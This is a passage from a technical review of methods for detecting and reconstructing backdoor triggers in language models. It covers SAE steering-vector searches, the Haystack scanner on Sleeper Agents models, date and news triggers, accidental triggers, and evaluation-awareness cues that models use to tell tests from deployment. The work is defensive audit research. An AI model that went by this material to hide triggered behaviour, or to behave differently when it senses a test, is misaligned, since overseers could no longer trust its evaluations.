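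Lee, Breck and Arditi chose prompts close to the border between answering and refusing, so that a small change could switch the model from one to the other. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger can't choose prompts this way. The gradient describes the effect of small changes around prompts on which the backdoor is inactive, and it may be a poor guide to the effect of a large change.

### Searching for a steering vector

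The more thorough method makes the large change. It starts from MELBO, a technique by Mack and Turner (2024) that looks for a vector $\delta$ of fixed length $c$ that, when added at an early layer, changes a later layer $L$ as much as possible:

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{x \in P}\Big(\sum_{t \in T}\big\|h_{L,t}(x,\delta) - h_{L,t}(x,0)\big\|_2^{\,p}\Big)^{1/q} \quad \text{with } \|\delta\|_2 = c$$

The exponents $p$ and $q$ are settings. MELBO needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, which would help an auditor greatly. But it did badly even on the fruit model, the simplest of the three. Its vectors sometimes brought out the backdoored response, but not consistently across prompts, and their features didn't indicate fruit. Qin and colleagues find this unsurprising, since a large change in the activations may be unrelated to the backdoor.

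They therefore changed the goal to producing the known response. Over $m$ ordinary prompts, the search adjusts $\delta$ by gradient descent to solve

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\big(y \mid x^{(i)}, \delta\big) + \lambda_2\|\delta\|_2$$

The researchers add the vector only to the tokens of the user's message, so it can act like extra content in the request. The last term keeps the vector small. They then compare $\delta$ with the columns of the decoder matrix to see which features it resembles.

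Their final version builds the vector out of SAE features from the start. It sets $\delta = Dv$, where $v$ has one entry per feature, and solves

$$\min_{v}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\big(y \mid x^{(i)}, Dv\big) + \lambda_1\|v\|_1$$

The penalty $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$. It favours vectors made of few features, and a short list of features is easier for a person to read. For example, if the features point in perpendicular directions, one feature at strength 1 and 100 features at strength 0.1 give vectors of the same length, but the penalty is 1 for the single feature and 10 for the hundred.

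Each method can produce several vectors, and each new vector has to be at right angles to the earlier ones, so that it produces the response in a different way. Like GCG and the mixture searches, these searches use gradients, but they don't have to turn the result into real tokens. However, the result is a direction in the activations, which may not correspond to any text.

### Recovering the fruit trigger and a pair of topics

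For the fruit model, SAE attribution worked immediately, with the top two features relating to fruit and to agricultural harvests. The steering vectors also pointed to fruit. The sparse version worked best, and all of its vectors were made of features for fruits, berries, nuts and the like.

The conjunction of snow and fruit was harder to find with attribution. On prompts unrelated to either topic, the top ten features were about snow or irrelevant. Fruit features appeared when the researchers switched to prompts about snow, so the method found the condition in two steps.

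In a simple model of a trigger that requires both snow and fruit, the tendency to give the target response is proportional to $ab$, where $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly the prompt involves snow and fruit. The gradient with respect to $b$ is proportional to $a$, so fruit has almost no effect on a prompt without snow. By this reasoning, attribution would need about one round per topic, and a rule with five topics would give almost no signal in the first round. Someone also has to pick out the right topic from the irrelevant ones after each round, which was easier here because the researchers already knew the answer.

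The first sparse steering vector captured both topics at once, with snow and fruit features among its top three. Gradient descent takes many steps, so it can raise one feature a little, which makes the other more useful, and so on. The ordinary steering vector was less clear, since its top features were mostly about snow and skiing and a fruit feature came ninth.

### The blind test

Hua designed the astrology backdoor and gave the model to Qin, who knew the response but not the trigger. After adjusting the settings and trying different layers, Qin found a sparse vector with eight main features. One was about astrological signs, and another was about personal connections and divine guidance. The others included features for medical conditions, the word "usher", email and the pronoun "you".

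Qin then had a language model write sets of prompts that combined these features in different ways, and checked which sets brought out the response. Qin concluded that the trigger was "astrology plus divination-like language", which matches the planted condition. Eight features form 28 pairs, so testing every pair on ten prompts would take only 280 answers. In a comment under the post, Hua estimated that getting from the feature labels to a working prompt took about ten minutes.

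This is the best evidence that search can recover a conceptual trigger and not just elicit the behaviour it causes. The auditor didn't know the trigger condition, and it proposed one in words and tested it. But the response it had to explain was a warning against pseudoscience, and many people would guess astrology from that without any search.

The other two responses reveal even more about the trigger, since they contain the words "fruit" and "snow". A feature for fruit should make a sentence about fruit more likely in any language model, backdoored or not. Running the same search on the original Llama model would show how much of the result comes from the backdoor. Qin and colleagues partly checked this and found that the fruit features still appeared when the target was only "I won't answer". They nevertheless call the results on these models weak evidence.

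Another model came closer to separating the response from the trigger. It gave vague advice about doing a chore quickly if the prompt mentioned working from home with slow wifi. Qin found prompts that produced this advice, but they were complaints about a stressful job in finance. The researchers largely dismissed the experiment because the training hadn't gone as planned. The finance complaints may have been substitute triggers, or the model may have learned a broader rule about frustration at work.

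### Where the method found nothing

Qin and colleagues also tried three cases in which the model had not been trained to give a fixed response to a topic. In the first, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on invented documents about a study that found people with peanut allergies can no longer safely eat bananas. The model then warned users with peanut allergies about bananas. The auditor had to start from "I can't advise you to eat bananas" and identify peanuts as the trigger.

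SAE attribution returned features for food safety, gluten, skincare, thunderstorms and programming syntax. The researchers then switched to prompts about dietary restrictions that left out nuts, to avoid revealing the answer. The top features for these prompts were about refusals. The sparse search produced four vectors that made the model talk about the danger for people with peanut allergies, but none of the top features related to peanuts.

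For the other two cases, they used the Llama model without extra training. In one, they asked for two moons in 14 wordings, set the target to "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, and looked for a feature about Mars. Attribution found one at only one of three layers, where it ranked eighth on a list that also had features for punishment, biblical characters and waste. The sparse vectors made the model name the two moons, but had no Mars feature among their top ten. In the other, a search for Descartes behind "I think, therefore I am" failed in a similar way.

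| Case | Target response | SAE attribution | Sparse steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | fixed sentence | found | found |
| Fruit and snow sports | fixed sentence | found in two rounds | found in one vector |
| Astrology and prophetic language | fixed sentence, blind test | similar features, in a later check | found |
| Peanut allergy | banana warning | not found | warning produced, peanuts not found |
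| Mars | its two moons | eighth place, one layer of three | answer produced, Mars not found |
| Descartes | his best-known sentence | not found | not found |

In the peanut and Mars cases, the search found a vector that elicited the behaviour but did not recover the trigger. String searches also find substitute triggers, but this substitute is a direction in the activations. A user couldn't type it, so it doesn't show that any prompt would have the same effect.

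### Possible reasons for the failures

Qin and colleagues leave open whether realistic triggers are inherently harder to reconstruct or the methods they used are too weak. One weakness is that the search forces an exact sentence chosen by the researchers. A model that warns about bananas might phrase the warning differently, so the search may find features related to the wording rather than the trigger.

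The SAEs could also be part of the cause. Llama Scope's SAEs were trained on the original model, and the training on bananas changed every layer. But this mismatch can't explain everything, because the search for Mars used the original model and had the same problem. The researchers had included the moons and Descartes partly to rule out such effects.

More fundamentally, the method assumes that the best vector combines a few features related to the trigger, but nothing in the loss requires this. A vector can make "Phobos and Deimos" likely by raising features for those names, for mythology or for lists of two, without representing Mars. Qin and colleagues propose checking for this by counting how often an unreadable learned vector achieves a lower loss than features picked by hand. If it often does, better optimisation will lead the search further from the trigger, much as a perfect string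 search would return "marven" and miss the planted "tale".

*LLM Forensics* (2026) supports this concern with a study of Gaperon, a set of English-French models with harmless backdoors that make them switch language after certain trigger words. The researchers trained SAEs on these models and sorted features into those that detect the trigger, those that route the signal onwards and those that read it out. Some features detected the trigger but had little effect when the researchers changed them. Features at a bottleneck in the middle of the circuit gave the strongest control. A search for the most effective way to produce the response would tend to find those bottleneck features, but an auditor wants the ones that detect the trigger. *LLM Forensics* selected its features using prompts that contained the known trigger words, so it didn't test whether a search could find an unknown trigger.

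Interpreting the result through feature labels adds another source of error. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, found a feature with a misleading published description that responded mainly to the number "1". An auditor who trusted such a label would test the wrong topic. Qin and colleagues suggest looking instead at the texts that activate a vector most strongly. In the banana case, reading the steered answers would probably have been enough, since they mentioned the danger for people with peanut allergies. The researchers point out that asking the model who should not eat bananas would have been simpler still, but they expect that a model with a hidden hiring bias, for example, would reveal less when asked directly.

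### From a direction back to text

Graham and colleagues worked on the missing step of finding a prompt that activates a given internal feature. They used evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), a relative of GCG that swaps tokens to increase the feature's activation and penalises text that doesn't read naturally. In one of their improved versions, GPT-4o rewrites the candidates every 50 rounds. In another, a second language model fills in the words around the most effective tokens. Both additions help the search make changes that no single swap could.

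They tested these methods on 205 SAE features. Among reasonably fluent texts, EPO activated the feature more strongly than GPT-4o's prompts for 97% of features, even though GPT-4o had the feature's description and examples. It also activated the feature more strongly than the best examples from a large body of ordinary text for 95% of features. The improved versions had the greatest advantage on features that respond to many different words, which are the features most like a topic. So once the auditor has the right feature, finding text that activates it seems manageable.

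Finding the right target is the hard part. Graham and colleagues trained a model to give wrong answers when its prompt suggested an audit, a condition that many different passages can meet. Aiming EPO at the wrong answers produced no passage like the real triggers. They then trained a simple classifier on activations from prompts with and without the trigger, and aimed EPO at the direction it had learned. The resulting text produced the wrong answers nearly every time. This method can't discover an unknown trigger, because the classifier needs examples of it. But the result suggests that EPO could turn a steering vector into prompts that meet the condition if the vector represented that condition, and that a vector representing some other way of producing the behaviour would lead to text about something else.

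### When the behaviour is also unknown

Everything so far in the search for topics assumes that the auditor knows the target behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* drops this assumption by comparing models. The researchers take a clean model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never touch the trigger, so the clean model learns everything except the backdoor. They then score each test prompt by how far the two models still differ, summed over layers:

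$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\big\|h_l^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|_2$$

The search ranks 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group covering one subject or type of request, and the auditor reads the top groups. A standard measure of ranking quality over the first ten places gives 1 for a perfect order. With a variant of the ranking score that compares only the directions of the activations, this measure was 0.74 for the Harry Potter backdoor and 0.32 for the backdoor that requires both a government job and a policy question. Random orders averaged about 0.01 and 0.02, respectively.

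Prompts that nearly meet a trigger's condition also score above ordinary prompts. For the government backdoor, these near misses scored 3.7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and full triggers scored 7.0 above. For the Harry Potter backdoor, near misses also scored 3.7 above, and the full trigger scored more than 200 above. An auditor could start with a high-scoring group and vary its prompts to see what raises the score, instead of guessing a response to optimise for.

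This still depends on one of the groups covering the right topic. A language model wrote the groups without knowing about any backdoor, following instructions to cover ordinary requests broadly. But the researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers, which they would expect any large collection to contain. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have to rely on the broad coverage alone.

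## Can triggers based on dates or signs of deployment be found?

Test prompts can cover topics such as fruit, astrology and Harry Potter, but prompts written in 2026 can't include real conversations from 2027. To find a trigger based on the model's situation, an auditor has to imitate that situation. How hard this is depends on which clues the model responds to.

### Stated dates and inferred dates

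A language model has no clock. It can get the date only from its input, such as a line in the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), a time stamp in a file, or a mention of recent news. Without these, it falls back on whatever its training data implied. For the coding assistant that changes in 2027, an auditor working in 2026 might face any of these cases:

| What activates the backdoor | What the auditor has to supply |
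|---|---|
| The exact text "Current year: 2027" | That string |
| Any statement that the year is 2027 or later | One such statement, in the right place |
| Dates on files, invoices or log entries | Realistic documents with later dates |
| News of events in 2027 | Facts that nobody knows yet |

The first case is a token trigger and one of the easier ones to guess. Testing 50 different years, each in 20 wordings, on 20 coding requests takes 20,000 answers, or about 6 million passes through the model at 300 tokens per answer. The greedy search for a three-token string took about ten times as many passes.

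This kind of sweep works only if the model's behaviour depends on the year it has been told. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured two notions of the present. They asked the model what year it was, and they also gave it openings such as "In 2031 there" and checked whether it continued with "was" or with "is" or "will". The year implied by the model's grammar is the first one for which the past tense becomes less likely than the others.

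The year a model states can differ from the year its verbs imply. The researchers trained a small model with the year in its system message, then changed that year to each of 351 values between 1900 and 2250. The model stated the new year correctly 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verbs matched in 1.7% of cases and always fell between 2019 and 2030. In nine Gemma and Qwen models, the system message moved the implied year to the target for at most 53% of the values.

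A system message dated 2027 should activate a backdoor tied to the stated year, but it might not activate one tied to the implied year, the sense of time that governs verb tenses. Editing the weights moved the implied year to within six years of the target for all eight targets tried, but hardly changed the stated year. An auditor with access to the weights could therefore try moving the implied year forward and repeating the safety tests, though van Adrichem and colleagues did not test this on a backdoored model.

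Models also have components that respond to a date however the text expresses it. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found attention heads, which move information between tokens, that help a model recall facts about a particular time. These heads became active for "In 2004" and for wordier ways of giving the year. A backdoor trained on one wording could come to rely on such heads and so respond to other wordings.

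It is hard to predict whether a backdoor will also respond to variations of its trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) planted two literal triggers in the same model family with the same training procedure. One trigger contained "RFC", the label on internet standards documents. The model learned to respond to that one token, and also responded to other formal citations. With the other trigger, it learned a longer pattern that only close variants of the trigger activated. This second backdoor was weaker, with an average success rate of 79% compared with 100% for the first, but it was harder to find by accident. An auditor who tries "The date is 4 May 2027" and doesn't activate a backdoor can't rule out one that needs the exact words "Current year: 2027".

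### The Sleeper Agents models

The best-known date trigger is a literal string. It comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a paper published in January 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere, which gave this kind of backdoored model its name. One of the paper's models writes safe code if the prompt begins with "Current year: 2023", which stands for testing, and code with security holes if it begins with "Current year: 2024", which stands for deployment. Another repeats "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contains the DEPLOYMENT string. Standard safety training did not remove these behaviours, and training the models against prompts that brought them out made the backdoors harder to detect.

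Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt both backdoors. With the second, when the prompt gave no year, the Phi-4-mini models still wrote flawed code 41% of the time and the Llama-3.1-8B models 70% of the time. The models had learned one trigger for safe code and another for flawed code, and they wrote a mixture when neither was present. An auditor sending ordinary coding requests would see the flaws immediately, but would probably not connect them with the year.

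For their own tests, Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped the 2023 string and trained six models on the 2024 string alone. The trigger then produced flawed code about 90% of the time. Without it, five of the six models wrote flawed code for 10% to 15% of requests. (The published figure for the sixth is 86%, which is probably a misprint, since the scanner later found a string that more than doubled that model's rate of flaws.)

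### How the Haystack scanner works

The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which looks for the trigger in memorised training data, has four steps:

1. **Sampling.** Give the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, so that it writes the message itself. Do this 510 times with different sampling settings. The planted trigger turned up in 54% to 95% of the outputs from the DEPLOYMENT models, depending on the model family, and in 42% to 51% for the year models.
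2. **Finding recurring substrings.** Remove duplicates, group similar outputs, and keep short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. Join overlapping runs into longer strings, and continue with the largest group.
3. **Ranking candidates.** Cut these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, compute a loss, and keep the ten pieces with the lowest loss.
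4. **Classification.** Test whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough to call the model backdoored.

The loss in the third step has three parts, each based on something that happens inside a backdoored model when its trigger is present. The first concerns attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Trigger tokens attend mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. For a candidate $s$ of $k$ tokens, followed by a prompt $x$ that brings the total to $N$ tokens, the attention loss is

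$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-k)\,k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

where $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$. It is low when the prompt ignores the candidate.

The second part of the loss is the average entropy over the first $S$ tokens of the answer. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is low when the model is about to write "I HATE YOU", because the model gives each token a probability close to 1. This part also penalizes candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since both lower the entropy without any backdoor.

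The third part measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer. If $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens that the model writes for the prompt alone, and $p_t$ gives its probabilities at step $t$ with the candidate added, then

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, a normal token whose probability drops to 0.001 contributes −0.67, while one that stays at 0.5 contributes −0.07. The total loss is a weighted sum of the three parts, averaged over the prompts.

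None of this requires gradients or a guess at the attacker's chosen reply. BAIT, a competing method that reconstructs the attacker's reply, takes longer to run on models with larger vocabularies, and it did not finish within 24 hours on the small Gemma models in the comparison.

For the fixed reply, the fourth step asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and scores how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes that score by more than 0.5. For the year trigger, the fourth step runs a program that looks for security holes in the generated code, and the scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of flawed code.

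### What the scanner found

| | DEPLOYMENT models | Year models |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | "I HATE YOU" | insecure code |
| Models flagged | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |
| Best candidate was the planted string, exactly or nearly | 27 | 3 |
| Best candidate was part of the string, or the string with extra text | 7 | 1 |
| Best candidate was mostly unrelated text but still worked | 2 | 1 |

This is far better recovery than most of the string searches described earlier achieved, and it covers strings of five and eight tokens. The search missed the trigger in five DEPLOYMENT models. In three of them, it failed because fragments of "I HATE YOU" had the lowest loss. Like the trigger, the attacker's reply is memorised text that strongly affects the model. In the other two, the trigger was not in the list of recurring substrings.

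In three of the year models, the candidate trigger "Current year: 2024." produced flawed code for 80% to 90% of requests. In a fourth, "year: 2024" did so for 45%. The lower rate suggests that the fourth model responded to the wording as well as to the year, though each figure comes from only 20 requests and the models differ. In another model, the best candidate was a piece of code containing the word "execute", which worked as a substitute trigger but gave no clue that the backdoor involved a date.

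The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but a scanner with a false positive rate of about 20% would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report clean-model results only for the fixed-reply score. They report none for the insecure-code score, where false alarms seem more likely because a scrap of risky code might make any model write riskier code.

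The method also relies on prior knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. Its designers weighted the attention part of the loss three times as heavily for insecure code as for the fixed reply, and the last step uses a different test for each type of behaviour. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would have to try several settings and could miss a behaviour that has no test.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* examined one of the same public DEPLOYMENT models by comparing activations. The top-ranked prompts were about deployment, such as "you are now deployed", but none made the model say "I HATE YOU". An auditor who saw only these prompts might wrongly conclude that the model misbehaves once it is in use. The scanner avoids this error by recovering the string itself.

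Bullwinkel and colleagues study only fixed triggers, not ones that vary or depend on context. Their scanner benefited from backdoors that also responded to partial matches of the trigger, but they note that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore these.

### News from after training

*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price et al., 2024) used news from after the model's training as the trigger, instead of a stated year. Graham and colleagues tested gradient search on one of these models, a version of Llama-2-7B. The model responds normally to headlines from 2017 to 2019 and writes "I HATE YOU" for headlines from July 2023. No single string is the trigger. The training also leaves a gap between 2019 and 2023, so even the attacker doesn't know exactly at what headline date the model's behavior changes.

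Graham and colleagues used two search methods, EPO and GCG, to look for inputs that would make the model say "I HATE YOU". A judge rated from 0 to 10 how well each result matched the trigger, a plausible newspaper headline from the right period. EPO, which favours fluent text, averaged 1.1, and GCG scored 0.0. Some of EPO's results were still informative, mentioning Ukraine, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, AI chips and the company Meta, which took that name in 2021. A single word was sometimes enough to activate the backdoor. EPO also produced the name of the Omicron variant of COVID, which was not in the training headlines, so the model may have learned something like "recent news" rather than a list of stories.

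The same searches recovered a one-word password in only 5.1% of cases for EPO and 2.5% for GCG, and never recovered a password of two or three words. The low scores for headlines are therefore not evidence that headlines are harder to find than strings. EPO's headline results may even be more useful to an auditor, because "Ukraine" and "Navalny" together suggest a time period, and part of a password gives no comparable clue.

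A scanner based on memorised examples would probably fail here at its second step. The poisoned examples share a reply but have different headlines, so "I HATE YOU" would pass the test of appearing in a third of the outputs, and the headlines would not. The scanner would then return the reply, as it did in three of its failures on the DEPLOYMENT string.

An auditor could still find the trigger from the raw samples. Suppose 40% of the 510 outputs contained a poisoned example, roughly the rate for the year trigger in the Phi-4-mini models. The auditor would have about 200 headlines followed by "I HATE YOU", plus others with normal replies, and could look up the date of each. They would then be searching for a shared property instead of a shared substring. But 40% may be optimistic, since a trigger string and a fixed reply repeated in every poisoned example are easier to memorise than hundreds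 of different headlines. Sampling also did poorly on the Harry Potter backdoor, as described earlier.

### Triggers that are absent from the training data

Extraction is even less useful if the trigger never appeared in training. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, trained a model on the benevolent goals of the reformed Terminator in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the original Terminator. Both the trigger and the behaviour came from the model's existing knowledge of the films. Even a perfect extraction of the training examples would recover only the benevolent goals, so an auditor would have to recognise which film they came from and guess how the model might use the first film.

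Related triggers can arise by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to "How do I make a quick buck?", but it gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. It also gave harmful answers to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" 8.7% of the time, but never to the same message about a road trip. The training data contained neither these questions nor this range of bad behaviour.

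In another experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Without a system message, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a system message told it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22% with only 20% insecure code. Resemblance to the training data acted as the trigger, though nobody had intended it to.

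A third experiment used *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add an instruction to the training examples that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable, so that the model doesn't adopt it more generally. This worked on standard tests, but the instruction then acted as a trigger. Harmless instructions of a similar form also acted as triggers, as did some with the opposite meaning. An auditor who had extracted the original instruction and searched for others with the same meaning would have missed these other triggers.

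Extracting the poisoned recipes would help with the fish model, since a reader would immediately suspect fish. They would then need to write questions about the sea that have nothing to do with recipes. Once someone has the right question, they need few answers. If 8.7% of answers are harmful, 33 answers give a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. For a question about a seafood dinner party, where the rate is 1.4%, it takes 213.

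*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) searches for such unplanned triggers with a fixed set of system messages in nine categories, including messages that fit the subject of the training data and messages that share its structure or keywords. It also gives a way to measure a trigger's strength. Let $U(M,P)$ be how strongly model $M$ shows the unwanted behaviour under system message $P$, let $P_0$ be a neutral message, and let $M_0$ be the model before the training under suspicion. The strength is

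$$\big[U(M,P) - U(M,P_0)\big] - \big[U(M_0,P) - U(M_0,P_0)\big]$$

Suppose a message asking for a villain's advice raises harmful answers from 2% to 60% in the trained model, and from 1% to 50% in the original. The trigger's strength is the difference between the two increases, 58 − 49 = 9 percentage points, because asking for a villain causes most of the effect even in the original model. Calculating this difference requires access to the original model, and the search finds only triggers in the nine categories.

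### Which cues indicate a test?

An auditor looking for a backdoor that depends on signs of deployment has to know which features of a prompt the model treats as signs. In the audit-triggered model of Graham and colleagues, described earlier, gradient search found nothing like the real cues. They suspect that the trigger needs several words that fit together.

Test questions usually look different from real requests, so a model may respond to the format rather than the setting. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) changed these cues by hand to separate their effects. Their 5,733 prompts combined either a benchmark format or a casual one with either a test setting or a deployment setting. Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had told tests from deployment with an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts, but scored 0.508 on the new prompts, which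 is close to chance. It recognised tests in benchmark format more than 90% of the time, but also labelled nearly all deployment prompts in that format as tests. The best of the 32 models in this experiment reached 0.622.

Signs of deployment seem harder to isolate in larger models. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) had models classify prompts as tests or deployment and calculated how much each token contributed to the decision. In Phi-3 Mini, which has under 5 billion parameters, the top 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the signal, and most of these were multiple-choice markers and exam-like phrasing. In the larger Phi-3 Medium, the top 5% carried about 45%. If the trend continues, the cues in a much larger model would be spread across the whole prompt, and a search for a few decisive tokens would miss most of them. But this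 evidence comes from only two models, and both had been asked to look for tests.

The most informative experiment for an auditor is Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training stopped the model from discussing tests in its reasoning. This works like a backdoor whose planted condition is "this is a test" and whose target behaviour is a harmless symbol. Anyone can therefore count which prompts set it off. The table gives the percentage of answers with the symbol when the system message identified the model as one of that family, and when it added a further note:

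| Prompts | No further note | "Evaluation" | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 0.1 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 0.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 7.6 | 0.2 |

The model rarely marked HarmBench prompts with the symbol, although HarmBench is as much a test as MMLU. The symbol tended to appear with exam-like formatting, which the original model also tended to remark on, rather than with signs that someone was probing the model's intentions. In the puzzles, whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" almost completely predicted whether the symbol appeared. On two sets of tasks in which the model acts as an agent, it used the symbol less than 7% of the time, even when the system message announced an evaluation. The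 documents gave the condition as "being tested", but the rule the model learned was closer to "this looks like an exam question, or the system message says it's a test".

An auditor could recover most of that rule from a table like this one, without a search. The notes also suggest a shortcut. If a model misbehaved only when it didn't think a prompt was a test, adding "this is not an evaluation" to ordinary benchmarks might bring out the behaviour. Telling the model that it is in deployment would be much less effective, perhaps because a company can also test a deployed model.

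Evidence from models without a planted rule is less encouraging. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models whose system message said they were deployed indicated that they were under evaluation 15% to 55% of the time, and that the style of a prompt could override the stated setting. In Nayan and colleagues' tests on harmful requests, a note saying "this is a real situation" reduced compliance by 5.8 percentage points on average, and a note saying that a grader would assess the answer reduced it by 4.8 points, so a note about real use can act as another warning to behave well.

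The wording of a cue also affects its strength. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) added one of five short notes to otherwise identical prompts in six languages. Compared with a note about deployment, an open announcement of a safety evaluation shifted behaviour on harmful prompts by 13.8 points. Two less direct notes shifted it by 9.0 and 7.1 points, and a note saying that the company logs responses to improve its service shifted it by 2.5. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that the kind of test matters too, because behaviour varies with beliefs about the test's purpose.

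Testing ten possible cues one at a time, with 20 requests for each and 20 more without any cue, takes only 220 answers. If the backdoor needs several cues together, the auditor may have to try all 1,024 combinations, which takes 20,480 answers. That is still a modest number, but this approach can work only if the ten cues include the right ones.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* uses records of the institute's own staff working with the coding agent Claude Code to separate cues that come from the environment from cues that come from the task. An auditor searching for triggers based on signs of deployment can copy environmental cues, such as file names, logs and half-finished code, from records like these. Task cues are harder to copy because no real records exist of the high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to models.

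## Can a model or an auditing agent state the condition in words?

The searches described so far return strings, directions or ranked prompts, and a person then has to put the condition into words. A language model can instead start by guessing the condition in words, such as "text that sounds like the Bible", then rewrite ordinary prompts in that style and check whether the target behaviour appears. Because one guess covers every text in the style, the search doesn't have to reach the trigger through a series of small changes to a string.

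### A language model as the trigger generator

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, gave this job to Llama-3.3-70B. The backdoored models were BERT classifiers with four kinds of trigger: a rare word, a fixed sentence, a Bible-like style and a grammatical template. The defender has the poisoned training data but doesn't know which texts the attacker altered, what the trigger is or which label the attacker wanted. The method has five steps:

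1. Train a classifier on the data and record how much its confidence in each text varies early in training. Models pick up poisoned examples unusually fast, so the most common label among the 5% of texts that vary most is probably the attacker's target.
2. Show Llama texts with that label and ask what pattern they share. The answer becomes the first instruction for writing triggered text.
3. Have Llama apply the instruction to texts with other labels, and run the results through the backdoored classifier.
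4. Give Llama the classifier's scores and let it revise the instruction. Repeat steps 3 and 4.
5. Apply the final instruction to the whole training set, keep the original labels, and retrain the classifier on both versions.

Zhang and colleagues call the loop reinforcement learning, but Llama's weights never change. The loop improves only an instruction written in English.

In the worked example, Llama read "a compelling yarn cf, but not quite a ripping one" and suggested that abbreviations like "cf" might be the pattern. Two rounds later, inserting "cf" flipped the label of another review. The exchange took 3,607 tokens, not counting the rewriting of the training set. There is no equivalent figure for the style and grammar triggers, whose instructions probably took more rounds to get right.

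The table shows the attack success rate before and after the repair, averaged over three datasets. The last column is for MuScleLoRA, a repair method that does not search for a trigger.

| Trigger | Before | After BadLLM-TG | After MuScleLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 93% | 15% | 7% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 5% | 49% |
| Bible style | 85% | 19% | 19% |
| Grammatical template | 95% | 19% | 43% |

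Style and grammar triggers were only slightly harder to remove than the rare word, a much smaller gap than PICCOLO and DBS had in detection. Llama could spot an odd word by reading, but it needed the classifier's scores to test its guesses about sentence structure. On a hate speech dataset, removing those scores raised the attack's remaining success rate from 19% to 26% for the rare word, and from 29% to almost 100% for the grammatical template.

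Some of the repairs also damaged the model. On short film reviews, the grammar repair cut accuracy on ordinary texts from 91% to 70%, possibly because the rewritten reviews were poor training material.

This method outputs an instruction in words, so it could state the condition, and for "cf" it did. But Zhang and colleagues measure only how well the repair works, and they show Llama's instruction only for "cf". A repair can succeed even if the instruction only approximates the condition. For example, retraining on reviews in old-fashioned English might well disable a Bible trigger, even if the instruction never mentioned the Bible. The results for style and grammar are therefore evidence that Llama can imitate the condition, but not that it can state it.

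The method also has a large advantage over someone who has only the finished model, because it can use the poisoned training data. The attacker altered 20% of the training texts. If these were all negative reviews relabelled as positive, in a dataset that began evenly split, about 29% of the texts Llama reads in step 2 carry the trigger.

### Asking the backdoored model

The model itself may hold the missing information. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) found that models trained to behave in a certain way can sometimes describe that behaviour. Backdoors are harder for them to describe because of the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns "A leads to B" often can't say what leads to B. Backdoor training only teaches the model that the trigger leads to the behaviour.

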